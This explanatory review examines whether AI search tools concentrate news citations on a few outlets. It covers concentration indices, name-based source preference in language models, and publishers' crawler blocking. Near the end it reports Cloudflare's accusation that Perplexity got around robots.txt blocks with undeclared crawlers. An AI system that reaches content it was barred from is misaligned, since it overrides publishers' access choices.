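Suppose a country's audience is as spread out as if it were split equally among ten outlets. Grok's ratio would reduce that to the equivalent of about eight, and Gemini's to fewer than five. All five results are statistically significant, but they don't hold in every country. In a third of the countries, Grok's citations were no more concentrated than traffic.

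Grouping outlets by owner lowers the ratio, averaged over the five systems, from 1.57 to 1.38. The ratio falls even though the difference between the two indices grows from 445 points to 600, because traffic, the base of the ratio, is already more concentrated by owner than by outlet. The owner figures cover at most 54 countries, and only 1,653 of the 4,584 news sites in the citation data have an owner on record.

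The ratio by owner tends to be higher in countries where ownership is more dispersed, with a correlation of −0.32. Carragher infers that AI systems may increase concentration most in the markets that are now the least concentrated. Part of this correlation could be a mathematical artifact, because the traffic index is the ratio's denominator, so an error that makes a country's traffic look too dispersed also makes its ratio too high. In absolute terms, citations are still most concentrated in the countries with the most concentrated ownership. The ratio was also lower where people trust the news more, though Carragher does not claim that trust explains this.

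The Ahrefs data have weaknesses for comparing countries. Ahrefs doesn't publish its full set of questions, which are mostly in English and weighted towards the United States. English-language outlets make up 27% of the sites in the data and get 40% of the traffic but 62% of the citations. A Polish newspaper may get few citations because hardly any of the questions are in Polish. When Carragher kept only English-language outlets, the ratio was still 1.51, and citations were more concentrated than traffic in 14 of the 16 remaining countries. "People Also Ask" questions are also general, and probably few concern the day's events.

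Carragher also checked the result on questions from real users, using the same AI Search Arena conversations that Yang had studied. The median ratios were between 1.60 and 1.76, in line with the Ahrefs results, but they came from as few as 13 countries, and the margin of error for OpenAI's model ran from 1.23 to 6.05. The ratio shrinks as the comparison includes more of a country's smaller outlets, although it stayed above 1 at every cut-off Carragher tried, from the top 10 outlets to the top 30.

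### State media and the language of the question

The mostly English Ahrefs data gave no sign that AI systems favour state-controlled media. Carragher found a difference between languages in the AI Search Arena data, where two-fifths of the prompts were not in English. When people asked in their country's own language, 16.7% of the citations to that country's outlets went to state-controlled media, compared with 6.0% when they asked in English. Russian prompts produced 5.3 times as many citations to Russian state media as English prompts did, and Mandarin prompts produced 2.5 times as many to Chinese state media.

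Carragher then compared state outlets with commercial outlets that had the same share of traffic, and found that AI systems cited the state outlets 1.65 times as often. The state outlets were cited about as often as their traffic would predict (their share of citations was 1.01 times their share of traffic), while the commercial outlets were cited less often than theirs would predict (0.61 times). In Russia, state outlets received only 0.78 times the citations that their traffic would predict, but the comparable commercial outlets had an even lower ratio.

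The finding also depends heavily on Russia and China, which account for 391 of the 426 citations to state media across the ten countries for which Carragher gives separate figures. Iran and Ukraine account for one each. The language of a question clearly affected which outlets Russian and Chinese users saw, but there is little evidence for other countries.

### Visits from AI answers

Citations don't show which links people follow. Zhou and colleagues also had Semrush's monthly estimates of visits from ChatGPT, Perplexity, Gemini, Claude and Grok to the 8,082 news and media sites they studied. In 2025, the HHI of those visits ranged from 166 for Grok to 475 for Perplexity, compared with 57 for conventional search. Visits from Grok were as concentrated as if 60 sites had shared them equally, and visits from Perplexity as if 21 had.

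All of these figures are far below the level that American merger authorities consider concentrated. The largest fifth of the sites received roughly 95% of the visits from every AI platform, just as they did from search, so smaller sites got very little from either. The extra concentration must therefore be almost entirely among the some 1,600 sites in that largest fifth, where a large regional newspaper could lose visits to the few sites at the top.

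Those few sites may not be newspapers. Newspapers received 23.6% of the visits from conventional search but only 6–13% of those from AI platforms. Academic journals received 1.7% of visits from search and 10–16% from AI platforms, while organisations and foundations received 10.9% and 22–34%. People who click on links in chatbot answers seem more likely than search users to want a study or an official source, or else chatbots show them more links to such sources. The HHI for newspapers alone could be quite different from that of the whole panel.

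Perplexity's referrals also became more concentrated, with their HHI rising from about 260 in late 2022, when the data begin, to about 590 at the end of 2025. According to Zhou and colleagues, publishers' blocking of Perplexity's crawlers explains little of this increase directly, because the sites that stayed open to Perplexity became only slightly more concentrated as a group. They think Perplexity's selection of sources or its users' choice of links is a more likely cause.

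### The whole web

Across all kinds of websites, however, ChatGPT's referrals were less concentrated than Google's. Shi and colleagues followed American desktop users from October 2024 to July 2025 and pooled all the visits that started from ChatGPT or Google. On the 10,000-point scale, and after an adjustment for the number of sites, the HHI was 55 for ChatGPT and 191 for Google. Google's referrals were thus about three and a half times as concentrated as ChatGPT's, and still almost twice as concentrated among only the most popular destinations.

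Reddit, Amazon and TikTok had larger shares of Google's referrals than of ChatGPT's, while ChatGPT sent relatively more people to academic publishers, reference works and software tools. Many Google searches are made to reach a large site the user already has in mind. A comparison of news outlets would leave out Reddit, Amazon and TikTok, so ChatGPT can spread visits more widely across the web than Google does and still send its news readers to fewer outlets. This difference in scope probably explains much of the conflict with Zhou and colleagues, although the two groups also used different traffic data.

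When Shi and colleagues compared ChatGPT and Google within the same household and week, ChatGPT's referrals were no longer spread more widely. Among households that followed at least ten links from each service, ChatGPT's referrals were more concentrated, with an index of 0.130 compared with 0.077 for Google on a scale from 0 to 1. They found no detectable difference when they lowered the minimum to one or two links, but many of the added households had followed too few links for the index to be informative. A household that follows two links either visits two sites and scores 0, or visits the same site twice and drops out of the calculation.

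In *The Rise of AI Search*, Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) also studied the whole web, but they counted links rather than visits, and their result was closer to those of the news studies. They ran 24,000 Google searches in 2024 and 2025, covering 243 countries, and compared the links in AI Overviews with those in the ordinary results. AI Overviews linked significantly more often to the world's 1,000 most-visited sites and significantly less often to less popular ones, including those outside the top million, where most small local publishers probably rank.

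The searches came from collections of general questions, shopping queries and COVID-19 queries, so the result is only indirect evidence about news. Aral and colleagues note that other audits found Reddit, Wikipedia and YouTube to be the leading sources for AI Overviews. If a YouTube video replaces a link to a county newspaper, the newspaper is no better off than if the *New York Times* had replaced it, but established news outlets gain nothing.

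### Small samples and short periods

Some of the measured concentration may come from counting too few citations. If an AI system cited 100 outlets equally often over the long run, the true HHI would be 100. A sample of only 50 citations would miss at least 50 of those outlets, so it would look more concentrated than the system is.

The size of this error follows from basic statistics. Write H for the true index on a scale from 0 to 1, which is the sum of the squares of the outlets' true shares. If an outlet has a true share p, the share observed in n independent citations varies by chance around p, with a variance of p(1 − p)/n. The average of its square is therefore p² + p(1 − p)/n. Adding this up over all outlets gives

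expected index = H + (1 − H)/n

If 100 outlets have equal shares of citations, H is 0.01, or an HHI of 100. A sample of 50 citations gives an expected index of 0.01 + 0.99/50 = 0.0298, or an HHI of 298, almost three times the true value. A sample of 5,000 gives an expected HHI of 102. Citations from the same answer are rarely independent, so the error is usually larger than it would be for the same number of independent citations.

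This error is unlikely to explain what Nielsen found. News outlets had about 40% of the links in the British experiment, or roughly 250 per tool. At that sample size, the error would inflate an HHI by at most about 40 points. It is also far too small to affect Shi and colleagues' pooled comparison, which includes 168,111 visits from ChatGPT. Any effect would make ChatGPT look more concentrated than it is, yet ChatGPT was less concentrated than Google.

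The amplification ratio is more vulnerable to small samples because it divides an index of citations, which may be few, by an index of visits, which number in the millions. In the AI Search Arena data, for example, Persian prompts produced only 28 citations to Iranian outlets. If the true HHI were 1,000 for both citations and traffic, a sample of 28 citations would give an expected HHI of 1,321, and so a ratio of 1.32 instead of 1. Carragher measured a similar ratio, 1.35, for ChatGPT with the much larger Ahrefs data.

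Small samples could also contribute to the higher ratios in dispersed markets. With 50 citations, a true HHI of 500 is measured as 690 on average, which is 38% too high, while a true HHI of 3,000 is measured as 3,140, only 5% too high. Researchers can remove this error by replacing the observed index, on a 0-to-1 scale, with (n × observed index − 1)/(n − 1), or avoid it by comparing the citations with an equally small random sample of visits. Shi and colleagues' adjustment doesn't address the error because it depends on the number of sites, not the number of clicks.

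IPPR's researchers noted that the sources AI tools cite "can change overnight", as Tobitt reported, and most of the citation counts cover a few weeks or less. This may be one reason the studies disagree about which system is the most concentrated. OpenAI's models were the most concentrated in Yang's data from spring 2025, but in IPPR's test that autumn ChatGPT relied less on its top outlet than the other three tools did. A system can also cite many outlets while its users click mainly on a few. Perplexity spread its citations widely in Yang's data, yet its visits were the most concentrated of any platform that Zhou and colleagues studied.

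### Amplifying or reshuffling

A ratio above 1 doesn't show which outlets gained. Suppose three newspapers have 50%, 30% and 20% of a country's readers, for an HHI of 3,800. If an AI system gives them 70%, 20% and 10% of its citations, the largest newspaper's lead grows, the HHI rises to 5,400 and the ratio is 1.42. The ratio would also be 1.42 if the system reversed their ranking, giving 70% to the smallest newspaper and 10% to the largest.

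In the British results, AI Overviews kept the BBC in first place with about its usual share, while ChatGPT and Gemini left it out and put *The Guardian* first. In the American test by Minici and colleagues, the models showed the *New York Times* and *The Guardian* less prominently than Google News did. Claude instead gave more space to the sites of government agencies such as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and campaign groups such as Human Rights Watch.

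The most-cited outlet was also the most-visited in only 21 of Carragher's 76 countries. Carragher also concludes that large outlets tend to get a smaller share of AI citations than of traffic. Citations are therefore often concentrated on outlets other than the market leader. Many of these are still established outlets by some measure. Reuters and the Associated Press, which led OpenAI's list in Yang's data, sell much of their reporting to other news organisations, so their names reach many more people than visit their websites.

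AI systems' citation rankings of news outlets also resemble one another more than they resemble rankings by traffic. When Carragher ranked each country's outlets, the median correlation was 0.65 between two systems' citation rankings and 0.51 between a system's citation ranking and the traffic ranking, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. If two systems' rankings were related only through traffic, they should correlate at about 0.51 × 0.51, or 0.26.

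Yang found less agreement. On a scale where 1 means identical citation patterns, models from different companies scored between 0.11 and 0.58, while models from the same company scored at least 0.82. The two results are compatible because Yang's measure gives most weight to the outlets at the top of each list, while Carragher's counts every outlet's position equally. AI systems may cite broadly the same outlets in a country but differ in which ones they cite most.

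Some of the agreement among the five systems in Carragher's data could come from the questions, since Ahrefs draws them from the same collection for each system. The systems may also use similar search indexes, or have learned from similar text which outlets have good reputations.

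## How an outlet's reputation enters a model's choice of source

A shared search index or shared training text could lead AI systems to cite the same outlets. The index determines which articles reach the model. The model learns from its training text to associate an outlet's name with good or bad journalism, which can affect its choice among those articles. An organisation that rates news sites can also give its ratings to the system before it answers or to the reader afterwards.

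No change to the model will help a county newspaper if the search index leaves out its report on the maternity ward. If the model receives the report but picks a national newspaper's version because of that newspaper's name, a higher place in the index may not help much either.

### Reputation inherited from the index

A model that chose sources at random from the search results would still cite large outlets often if the search engine returned them often. Its citations would reflect whatever advantage those outlets get from links, clicks or newsroom size, even if the model did not recognise their names.

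A search service narrows the options before a model chooses a source. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) had 12 models search the live web for products, hotels and research papers through Tavily, a search service for AI software. In each field, four websites supplied about a quarter of all the results. The models saw a title, a short excerpt and a web address for at most ten results per search, and they couldn't open the pages. Earlier research had found that the order of the options also affects models' choices, so a high ranking may make a site more likely both to appear in the results and to be chosen from them.

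### Models' ratings of news outlets

The reputation an outlet gained in a model's training is easiest to see when the model has no other information about the outlet. In *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, Yang and Menczer (2023) gave models only the web addresses of news sites and asked them to score each site's credibility from 0 to 1, or answer −1 if they had no information about it. The latest version of the study covers 7,523 sites and nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta that were available in 2024. All nine models gave Reuters more than 0.9.

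On the sites that every model rated, the average correlation was 0.79 between two models' scores, but only 0.50 between a model's scores and those of human experts. What the models share with the experts would explain a correlation of only about 0.25 between two models, so the models must have something else in common, as with the citation rankings in Carragher's data. Yang and Menczer suggest that models summarise descriptions of outlets from their training text, much of which is probably the same across companies. Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) found in *Decoding AI Judgment* that models associate credibility with particular features of language, which would fit that explanation.

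Only 3,077 of the sites, or 41%, got a rating from all nine models. The less popular a site was, the less likely a model was to rate it. Within each company's range, larger models declined more often and smaller ones made more mistakes. For example, five of the nine mistook aldf.com, the site of the American Lyme Disease Foundation, for that of the Animal Legal Defense Fund. Among the sites that got a rating, Yang and Menczer found no clear link between a site's popularity and the accuracy of its rating, so an obscure outlet's main problem was getting a rating at all.

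How obscure an outlet is to a model also depends on the outlet's country. Prama and Islam (2025) asked nine models to rate the 20 most popular news outlets in Bangladesh, and the larger models often declined.

Newer models have the same difficulty with unfamiliar sites. In *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?*, Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to sort 60 sites, half new and half established, into low, medium and high credibility from its own knowledge. It got about 56% right, compared with the third expected from guessing. The researchers' own method got 92% right by assessing the sites' articles for accuracy, bias and propaganda, without being given the sites' names.

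That comparison favors their method, which had learned from 240 other sites how Media Bias/Fact Check, the source of the correct answers, tends to rate sites. It still shows that a site's articles can contain enough evidence to judge the site without using its reputation. When Eldifrawi and colleagues also let the method use a site's popularity, measured by the links pointing to it, popularity carried only 0.4% of the weight. The method needed a reasonable number of articles from each site, and in one test all its mistakes were on sites with fewer than eight.

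Some of the models' explanations were guesses based on a site's name. Meta's Llama 3.3 took witneygazette.com for a local news site in Oxfordshire and rated it medium, citing its "relatively narrow scope". Media Bias/Fact Check rates the site high, and Eldifrawi and colleagues say the guess about local news was wrong. A model that treats local coverage as a weakness could also underrate real local newspapers. Guesses can also help a bad site. Google's Gemma 3 described gooddaytemple.com, which has a low rating, as an established Californian charity with four stars from a charity evaluator. Llama 3.3 correctly rated the same site low, but only because it could find no information about it.

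### The same story under another name

Ratings like these affect citations only if they influence which article a model picks. Source preference is a model's tendency to choose an item because of who published it, when the content is equal. Khan, Amani and colleagues looked for it in 12 models from six developers in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026).

Researchers used ChatGPT to write pairs of short news items that reported the same event in different words, such as a Chicago concert that ended early because of rain. They attached a different outlet's name to each item and asked the model being tested, in the role of a news editor, which one better met journalistic standards. The experiment used 25 pairs of stories and 60 mostly American outlets, with 20 each from the left, right and centre. The researchers paired every outlet with every other equally often, so a model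 that ignored the names should have chosen each outlet about half the time.

Khan and colleagues measured the strength of a model's preferences as the standard deviation of the outlets' win rates, in percentage points. A model that ignored the names would score about 0. A model that ranked the 60 outlets in a strict order and always chose the higher-ranked one would score about 29.

| Developer | Smaller model | Spread | Larger model | Spread |
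|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7.6 | Qwen2.5-7B | 21.1 |
| Meta | Llama-3.2-1B | 10.7 | Llama-3.1-8B | 19.0 |
| Microsoft | Phi-4-Mini | 18.2 | Phi-4 | 19.6 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 Nano | 21.0 | GPT-4.1 Mini | 18.1 |
| Mistral | Ministral-8B | 16.9 | Mistral-Nemo | 10.3 |

Khan and colleagues conclude that larger models have stronger preferences. The difference is large for Alibaba's and Meta's models but slight for Microsoft's, and in the OpenAI and Mistral pairs the smaller model has the stronger preferences. Later training also affects preferences. DeepSeek's version of Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the output of DeepSeek's own model, had a spread of only 4.1, although it started from the same base model as Meta's version.

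When the researchers removed the articles and asked only which of two outlets had higher standards, eight of the 12 models scored between 27.6 and 29.2, close to a strict ranking. Reading an article therefore weakened the effect of the name but didn't remove it. Models with strong preferences also tended to rank the outlets similarly.

An outlet's fame alone doesn't explain its ranking. Khan and colleagues searched ten large collections of training text for documents that contained both an outlet's name and the phrase "journalistic standards". Fox News appeared in many such documents but ranked low, while CNN and the BBC appeared in fewer and ranked high. What people write about an outlet may matter more than how often they mention it, though the researchers don't settle on a cause.

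### Real articles with the names exchanged

The invented stories were nearly identical, whereas real outlets cover an event differently. For a more realistic test, Khan and colleagues used 3,855 news events from AllSides, a site that presents an article from the left, the centre and the right on each event. The model had to choose one of the three articles and explain its choice, again as an editor applying journalistic standards. The researchers varied the order of the articles and ran each model under six conditions:

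- one with the outlets' names hidden
- one with the names shown
- one with the names shown and an instruction to disregard preconceptions about outlets
- three with the names exchanged between political groups, so that, for instance, a right-leaning outlet's article carried a left-leaning outlet's name

Showing the outlets' names substantially changed which articles the models chose. Most models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets, and swapping the names shifted their choices towards the articles that now carried those outlets' names. The models often chose articles from right-leaning outlets when these appeared under a left-leaning or centrist name. Much of their apparent political preference was therefore a preference for particular outlets. Several developers' smaller models chose more evenly. Telling the models to disregard preconceptions had little effect.

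This is the closest of these experiments to what an AI news intermediary does, but it has two limits. First, AllSides' editors had already narrowed each event to three outlets, one from each political group, so the test can't show how a model would divide its citations among fifty. Second, an editor asked about journalistic standards might reasonably consider an outlet's record, while a reader who asks about a hospital isn't requesting that judgement so directly.

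Liao and Cao (2026), in *Brand-as-Memory*, found a similar effect in models that read images. They showed the models screenshots of news articles, changing only the name at the top of the page, and asked whether this was a credible news source. For one 7-billion-parameter model, the probability of "yes" over "no" was about 99.8% under the *New York Times*' name and 1% under the *National Enquirer*'s. The model's ranking of eight outlets correlated at 0.88 with Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings, although with so few outlets the true figure could be from 0.26 to 1.

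The outlet's name counted about 1.8 times as much as the quality of the article's evidence. This is partly sensible, since the question was about the source. But the model ranked the *Daily Mail* above the *Daily Mirror*, while Media Bias/Fact Check ranks them the other way round. Liao and Cao also found stronger effects in larger models, but the effect differed almost fivefold between two models with 7 billion parameters, which they attribute to differences in training data.

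### Source preference in live search

Items in ordinary search results differ in quality as well as source, so a model might often pick Amazon because the products there are better. Song and colleagues therefore compared items from different sites that met exactly the same requirements in a user's request. Another AI model labeled which requirements each item met, with the item's source hidden.

The researchers also removed the effect of position. They showed the model each list of results repeatedly, moving every item along one place each time, until each item had occupied every position once. They could then compare how often the model chose each item of a matched pair when both had been in the same position, such as third.

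A simple average of these comparisons would flatter a site that mostly faced weak competitors. Song and colleagues therefore fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which estimates a rating for each competitor from the results of many paired contests, much as chess ratings do. If two sites have ratings β₁ and β₂, the three possible outcomes occur in these proportions:

only item 1 chosen : only item 2 chosen : tie = exp(β₁) : exp(β₂) : ν × exp((β₁ + β₂)/2)

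A tie means that the model chose both items or neither, and ν sets how common ties are. An average site has a rating of 0. A site's preference score, τ, is how much more often the model would choose its item than an equally good one from an average site:

τ = (exp(β) − 1) / (exp(β) + 1 + ν × exp(β/2))

If β is 0.6 and ν is 2, the model chooses only this site's item in 33% of comparisons and only the average site's item in 18%. The other 49% are ties. The score is therefore 15 percentage points, which equals the median that Song and colleagues found for preferred sites among the most frequent search results. The median for sites that models avoided was −18 points.

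The models largely agreed on which sites to prefer. All 12 favoured Walmart, but only two favoured Target, a similar general retailer. Ten favoured Booking.com, while half avoided Expedia.

Song and colleagues then compared pairs of items in which one met one fewer requirement than the other. They counted the comparisons in which the model chose exactly one of the two.

| Site offering the worse item | Site offering the better item | How often the worse item won (median) |
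|---|---|---|
| Preferred | Avoided | 68% |
| Neutral | Neutral | 19% |
| Avoided | Preferred | 2% |

A preferred site might also write clearer descriptions, so these results don't prove that the name itself made the difference. To test this, the researchers swapped the sites' names and addresses but kept the descriptions the same. Every model chose the same item more often under a preferred site's name. The increase was 19 to 65 percentage points for shopping, 9 to 21 for research papers and 3 to 24 for hotels. When the researchers hid the names and addresses, the preferences became weaker but didn't disappear. In most models, restoring the web address alone brought back over 80% of the difference.

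None of the three fields was news, so applying these results to news outlets is an inference. The size of the effect differed between shopping and hotels, so it may differ for news too. News stories also rarely come with a checklist of requirements, which makes it harder to say that one article on a hospital closure meets exactly one more requirement than another.

### Two reasons to rely on a name

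Song and colleagues noticed that sites whose items met requests well tended to have higher preference scores. A model could have learned in training that a site's name is a useful shortcut for judging its items, and kept using it when the items were equally good.

The researchers tested this by inventing retailers, among them Kelto and Varnis, and training three small models on 5,000 choices between products. The training rewarded choosing the better product, whatever its label. When a retailer's name was on the better product in 80% of the training choices, the models went on to choose that retailer 70–75% of the time between two equally good products. They chose it 25–29% of the time when its name had been on the better product in 20% of the training choices, and about half the time when the split had been even.

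If people who rate a chatbot's answers prefer those based on Reuters reports because the reports are more complete, training on their ratings could teach the model to favour Reuters even when another outlet's report is just as complete. This could happen even if the raters don't care about the outlet's name.

A model may also use the name to fill in missing information. When a shopper asked for a low price and a result showed no price, some models gave the preferred retailer's usually low prices as a reason for choosing it. Song and colleagues tested five models on pairs of equally suitable products, then added the same acceptable price to both. The preferred retailer's share fell in all five models, from 87.6% to 59.3% in one but only from 96.4% to 93.6% in another. Missing prices therefore explain much of the first model's preference but little of the second's.

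Search results show little of a news article. A two-line excerpt about a maternity ward won't usually show whether the reporter saw the hospital's accounts or spoke to its doctors. If the article is from the Associated Press, a model may treat it as if the reporter did.

### An outlet the model has hardly seen

Now suppose that a news site opened in the county last month and broke the story. The model can't have learned to associate the site's name with good reporting, because the name doesn't appear in the training text. According to Khan and colleagues, GPT-4.1 Mini was released in April 2025 but has a knowledge cutoff of June 2024, so its training text would contain nothing about an outlet that opened in the ten months before its release.

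An unknown name doesn't necessarily count against an outlet. Before their training, the models in the experiment with invented retailers showed almost no preference between two unfamiliar names. The new site's difficulty would come from competing with familiar outlets. If a model treated it like an average site in the Bradley–Terry example above, and a preferred outlet had an equally good article, the model would choose only the preferred outlet 33% of the time and only the new site 18% of the time. Song and colleagues didn't test invented names against well-known ones, so the real gap could be larger or smaller.

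An outlet that models avoid may even do worse than one unknown to them. In Song and colleagues' tests, coming from an avoided site usually reduced a better item's chance of being chosen more than competing with an item from a preferred site did. A tabloid with millions of readers that models avoid could therefore be chosen less often than an unknown site.

When an excerpt doesn't show what the reporter checked, the new site is at a greater disadvantage than the Associated Press. The agency's record leads the model to assume that its reporter made adequate checks, but the new site has no such record. The model might then rely on the site's name, as Llama 3.3 did with witneygazette.com. A longer excerpt that named the reporter's sources would reduce the need for guesswork.

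The new site could also advertise its credentials, but models don't respond to these consistently. When Khan and colleagues replaced outlets' names with facts about them, some models favored outlets with more social media followers and others those with fewer. Models also often weighted an outlet's age differently depending on whether the researchers stated it in years or gave its founding year.

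For research papers, the models' choice of source depended on the subject. They chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for papers about health but only 19% for papers about computer vision. If their choice of news outlet depended on place in a similar way, that would help a county newspaper on county news. But Khan and colleagues found that subject mattered less for news outlets, and they didn't test local expertise.

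### Ratings from outside

NewsGuard, an American company whose journalists rate the reliability of news sites, announced in May 2026 that its ratings now appear in ChatGPT and Gemini responses. According to NewsGuard (2026), its browser extension, which costs $4.95 a month, adds the ratings by placing a score beside each source the chatbot has cited. If ChatGPT cites the Russian state news agency TASS, for example, a subscriber sees its score of 15 out of 100 and a warning.

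NewsGuard controls the scores and how they look, and users decide whether to pay for them. The announcement doesn't mention any role for OpenAI or Google. The labels appear after the model has chosen its sources, so they can't change which outlets it cites. They might change which links subscribers follow, but NewsGuard gives no figures on that.

Ratings have much more influence when a system applies them before it answers. NewsGuard's own chatbot, NewsGuard AI, draws only on sources the company's journalists have rated as generally reliable. A small outlet with a good rating could do well there, because its size wouldn't keep it out, but unrated outlets are excluded along with those that failed. NewsGuard says it covers more than 35,000 sources, which account for over 95% of online engagement, but a site that opened last month is probably not among them.

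It isn't publicly known whether the large chatbots use outside ratings in this way. Yang and Menczer mention leaked instructions that appear to tell chatbots to consider the quality and credibility of sources when searching, but the companies hadn't confirmed them. An instruction to prefer credible sources could also leave the model to rely on what it learned in training. Published ratings can be part of the training text too. Media Bias/Fact Check posts its ratings on the open web, which may be one reason the model Liao and Cao tested agreed so well with those ratings.

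### From the laboratory to real citations

Source preference can concentrate citations only if the model can identify each article's publisher. This is likely in AI search, since results normally come with web addresses, and the address alone produced most of the effect in Song and colleagues' tests. If the county newspaper is the only outlet with the story, the preference can't change which outlet is cited. If an answer has room for six links, a preference for the Associated Press may add the agency to the list without removing the newspaper. Khan and colleagues' models could choose only one article, which probably makes the effect look larger than it would be in an answer with many links.

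The preferred outlets would also have to be the ones that already appear most. Suppose again that three newspapers have shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, this time of the search results, and that the model cites 40% of the articles it receives from one favourite newspaper and 25% of those from the other two.

| Model's favourite | Shares of citations | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50%, 30%, 20% | 3,800 |
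| The largest newspaper | 62%, 23%, 15% | 4,556 |
| The smallest newspaper | 45%, 27%, 29% | 3,527 |

The same 15-point preference raises concentration in one case and lowers it in the other. Both effects may occur in practice. A preference for the BBC would direct more citations to the outlet that British readers already use most. A preference against Fox News, which ranked low in Khan and colleagues' tests, would reduce citations to one of the largest American news sites and could increase citations to smaller ones.

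The models in use would also have to behave like those in the experiments. Khan and colleagues tested mostly small models, all from 2025 or earlier. Song and colleagues included newer ones, such as GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, and still found strong preferences, but not for news.

The rankings of real citations in Carragher's data resemble one another, much as the credibility ratings in Yang and Menczer's study do. Learned reputation could explain the similar rankings, but so could similar search indexes. None of these experiments separates the two explanations inside a working AI search product, and none measures how models choose between a county newspaper and a national one on the same local story.

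Researchers could run such a test by collecting the articles that an AI search system retrieves for real news questions and having its model choose among them with the outlets' names shown, hidden and swapped. The difference in HHI between the first two conditions would show how much the names affect concentration. Any concentration that remained with the names hidden would come from the search index and the articles themselves.

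Even then, the result would apply only to articles that the system can fetch. The models that Khan and colleagues tested, including OpenAI's, ranked the BBC high. But OpenAI suggested that ChatGPT left the BBC out in IPPR's British test because the BBC wished to be left out. If so, its high ranking couldn't have helped it there.

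## How blocking, paywalls and licensing deals decide who can be cited

Publishers usually use robots.txt, a text file that lists which crawlers may fetch which pages of a site, to tell AI companies to stay away. The BBC uses its file to block the crawlers of Perplexity and other AI companies. The effect of a block depends first on what the crawler is for.

### What each crawler does

The large AI companies give their crawlers a different name for each job. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues, 2026) sorts these jobs into three groups.

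| Purpose | Crawlers | What a publisher gives up by blocking them |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting training data | GPTBot (OpenAI), ClaudeBot (Anthropic) | A place in the text that future models learn from |
| Indexing pages for search | OAI-SearchBot, Claude-SearchBot, PerplexityBot | A place in the results from which the system picks its sources |
| Fetching a page at a user's request | ChatGPT-User, Claude-User, Perplexity-User | The chance that an assistant reads the page when a user asks it to |

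A county newspaper could therefore block GPTBot to ask OpenAI not to train on its report on the maternity ward, and allow OAI-SearchBot so that ChatGPT could still find and cite it. The request applies only to future training. When France's competition authority investigated how Google had trained its chatbot Bard, now Gemini, Google answered that it couldn't remove sites that had already contributed to the model (Papaevangelou, Rebillard and Smyrnaios, 2024, *De l'internet à l'IA, bis repetita entre médias et géants du numérique?*).

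Publishers can also block a crawler without meaning to. A robots.txt file can set rules for crawlers by name, or use an asterisk to cover all those it doesn't name. A newspaper that allows Google's crawler by name and blocks all others with an asterisk also blocks OAI-SearchBot, even if its staff don't know that crawler exists.

Robots.txt is only a request, and Mehri and colleagues cite a controlled study in which compliance varied by type of crawler and fell as the instructions became stricter. A firewall or content delivery network can block a crawler outright. If a paywall hides the text from crawlers as well as readers, an AI system can fetch the page but gets only a headline and a few lines, while it can get the whole article from a free competitor.

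That may have helped Germany's public broadcasters, which publish their news online for free. The German think tank Agora tested five AI systems with news questions, and four cited the public broadcasters most often, according to a summary by the communications agency Fink & Fuchs. The agency credits the broadcasters' reputation as well as their free access.

### Why Google was different

Google uses the same search index for AI Overviews and ordinary results, so publishers couldn't use robots.txt to leave one and stay in the other. They could limit the excerpts Google showed, and Google's *Our approach to website controls for Search AI features* notes that these limits also apply to AI Overviews. But the limits also shorten a site's entry in the ordinary results.

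In September 2023 Google added Google-Extended, a name publishers can list in robots.txt to stop Google from training Gemini on their pages or using them in Gemini's answers. It has no crawler of its own and does not cover AI Overviews. Papaevangelou and colleagues report that several publishers told the French authority they found it ambiguous and feared that using it would also make them lose their place in search.

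For about eighteen months, according to the trade publication PPC Land (2026), publishers could leave AI Overviews only by giving up visibility in ordinary search. Google began testing a separate switch on 3 June 2026, the day Britain's competition regulator ordered it to offer one. Sites that opt out get no visits from AI Overviews or from AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search. Google promises in *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* that opting out won't affect a site's ranking elsewhere in search. The switch doesn't cover the Gemini app, as 9to5Google points out, so publishers still need Google-Extended to opt out there.

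According to PPC Land, the switch had reached only some site owners by August, and sites stay in the AI features unless they opt out. The marketing agency Herdl says owners in the United States and elsewhere have reported seeing it too. The search analyst John Shehata, quoted by Search Engine Journal, expects news publishers that opt out to also lose their place in the Top Stories carousel that Google sometimes puts inside an AI Overview. Google hasn't confirmed this.

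### The BBC on four AI tools

The new switch didn't exist when IPPR ran its British test in autumn 2025, so the BBC's results reflected the controls it had at the time.

| AI tool | Control open to the BBC | Answers that used the BBC |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Robots.txt block | 0% |
| Gemini | Opt-out with no effect on search | 0% |
| Perplexity | Robots.txt block | 36% |
| Google AI Overviews | None without losing search visibility | 52.5% |

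The most useful comparison is between Google's two products, Gemini and AI Overviews. The BBC was the top source in one and absent from the other, although Google presumably has much the same information about the BBC's reputation for both. Differences in access explain this better than any preference for or against the BBC's name. However, the two products could also rank sources differently, and IPPR attributes the BBC's absence only partly to the rules on access.

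Perplexity cited the BBC often despite the block and the BBC's threat to sue. Tobitt reports that Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites, accused Perplexity of getting around such blocks with undeclared crawlers. Perplexity replied that it respects robots.txt but also works with outside companies that crawl the web, and that it had changed its agreements with those companies so that they respect it too.

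### Who blocks

The BBC is typical of the publishers that block. Zhou and colleagues used the Wayback Machine and Common Crawl web archives to reconstruct the robots.txt files of their 8,082 news and media sites month by month. They counted a site as blocking a platform if it disallowed the platform's search crawler or user-request crawler. They left out crawlers used only for training.

By December 2025, 2,613 sites had blocked ChatGPT at some point and 2,331 had blocked Perplexity, but only 484 had blocked Claude and 271 Grok. The count for Gemini is 2,871 with the Google-Extended control included and 412 without it.

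Newspapers made up 26% of the sites but 47–96% of those blocking each platform. Sites with one of Media Bias/Fact Check's two highest ratings for factual reporting made up 55% of the sample and at least 85% of the blockers. The smallest fifth of sites made up at most 8% of the blockers. Zhou and colleagues describe the blockers as disproportionately the largest outlets, but their figure of 75–95% covers the largest three-fifths of sites, which would make up 60% of the blockers if size made no difference.

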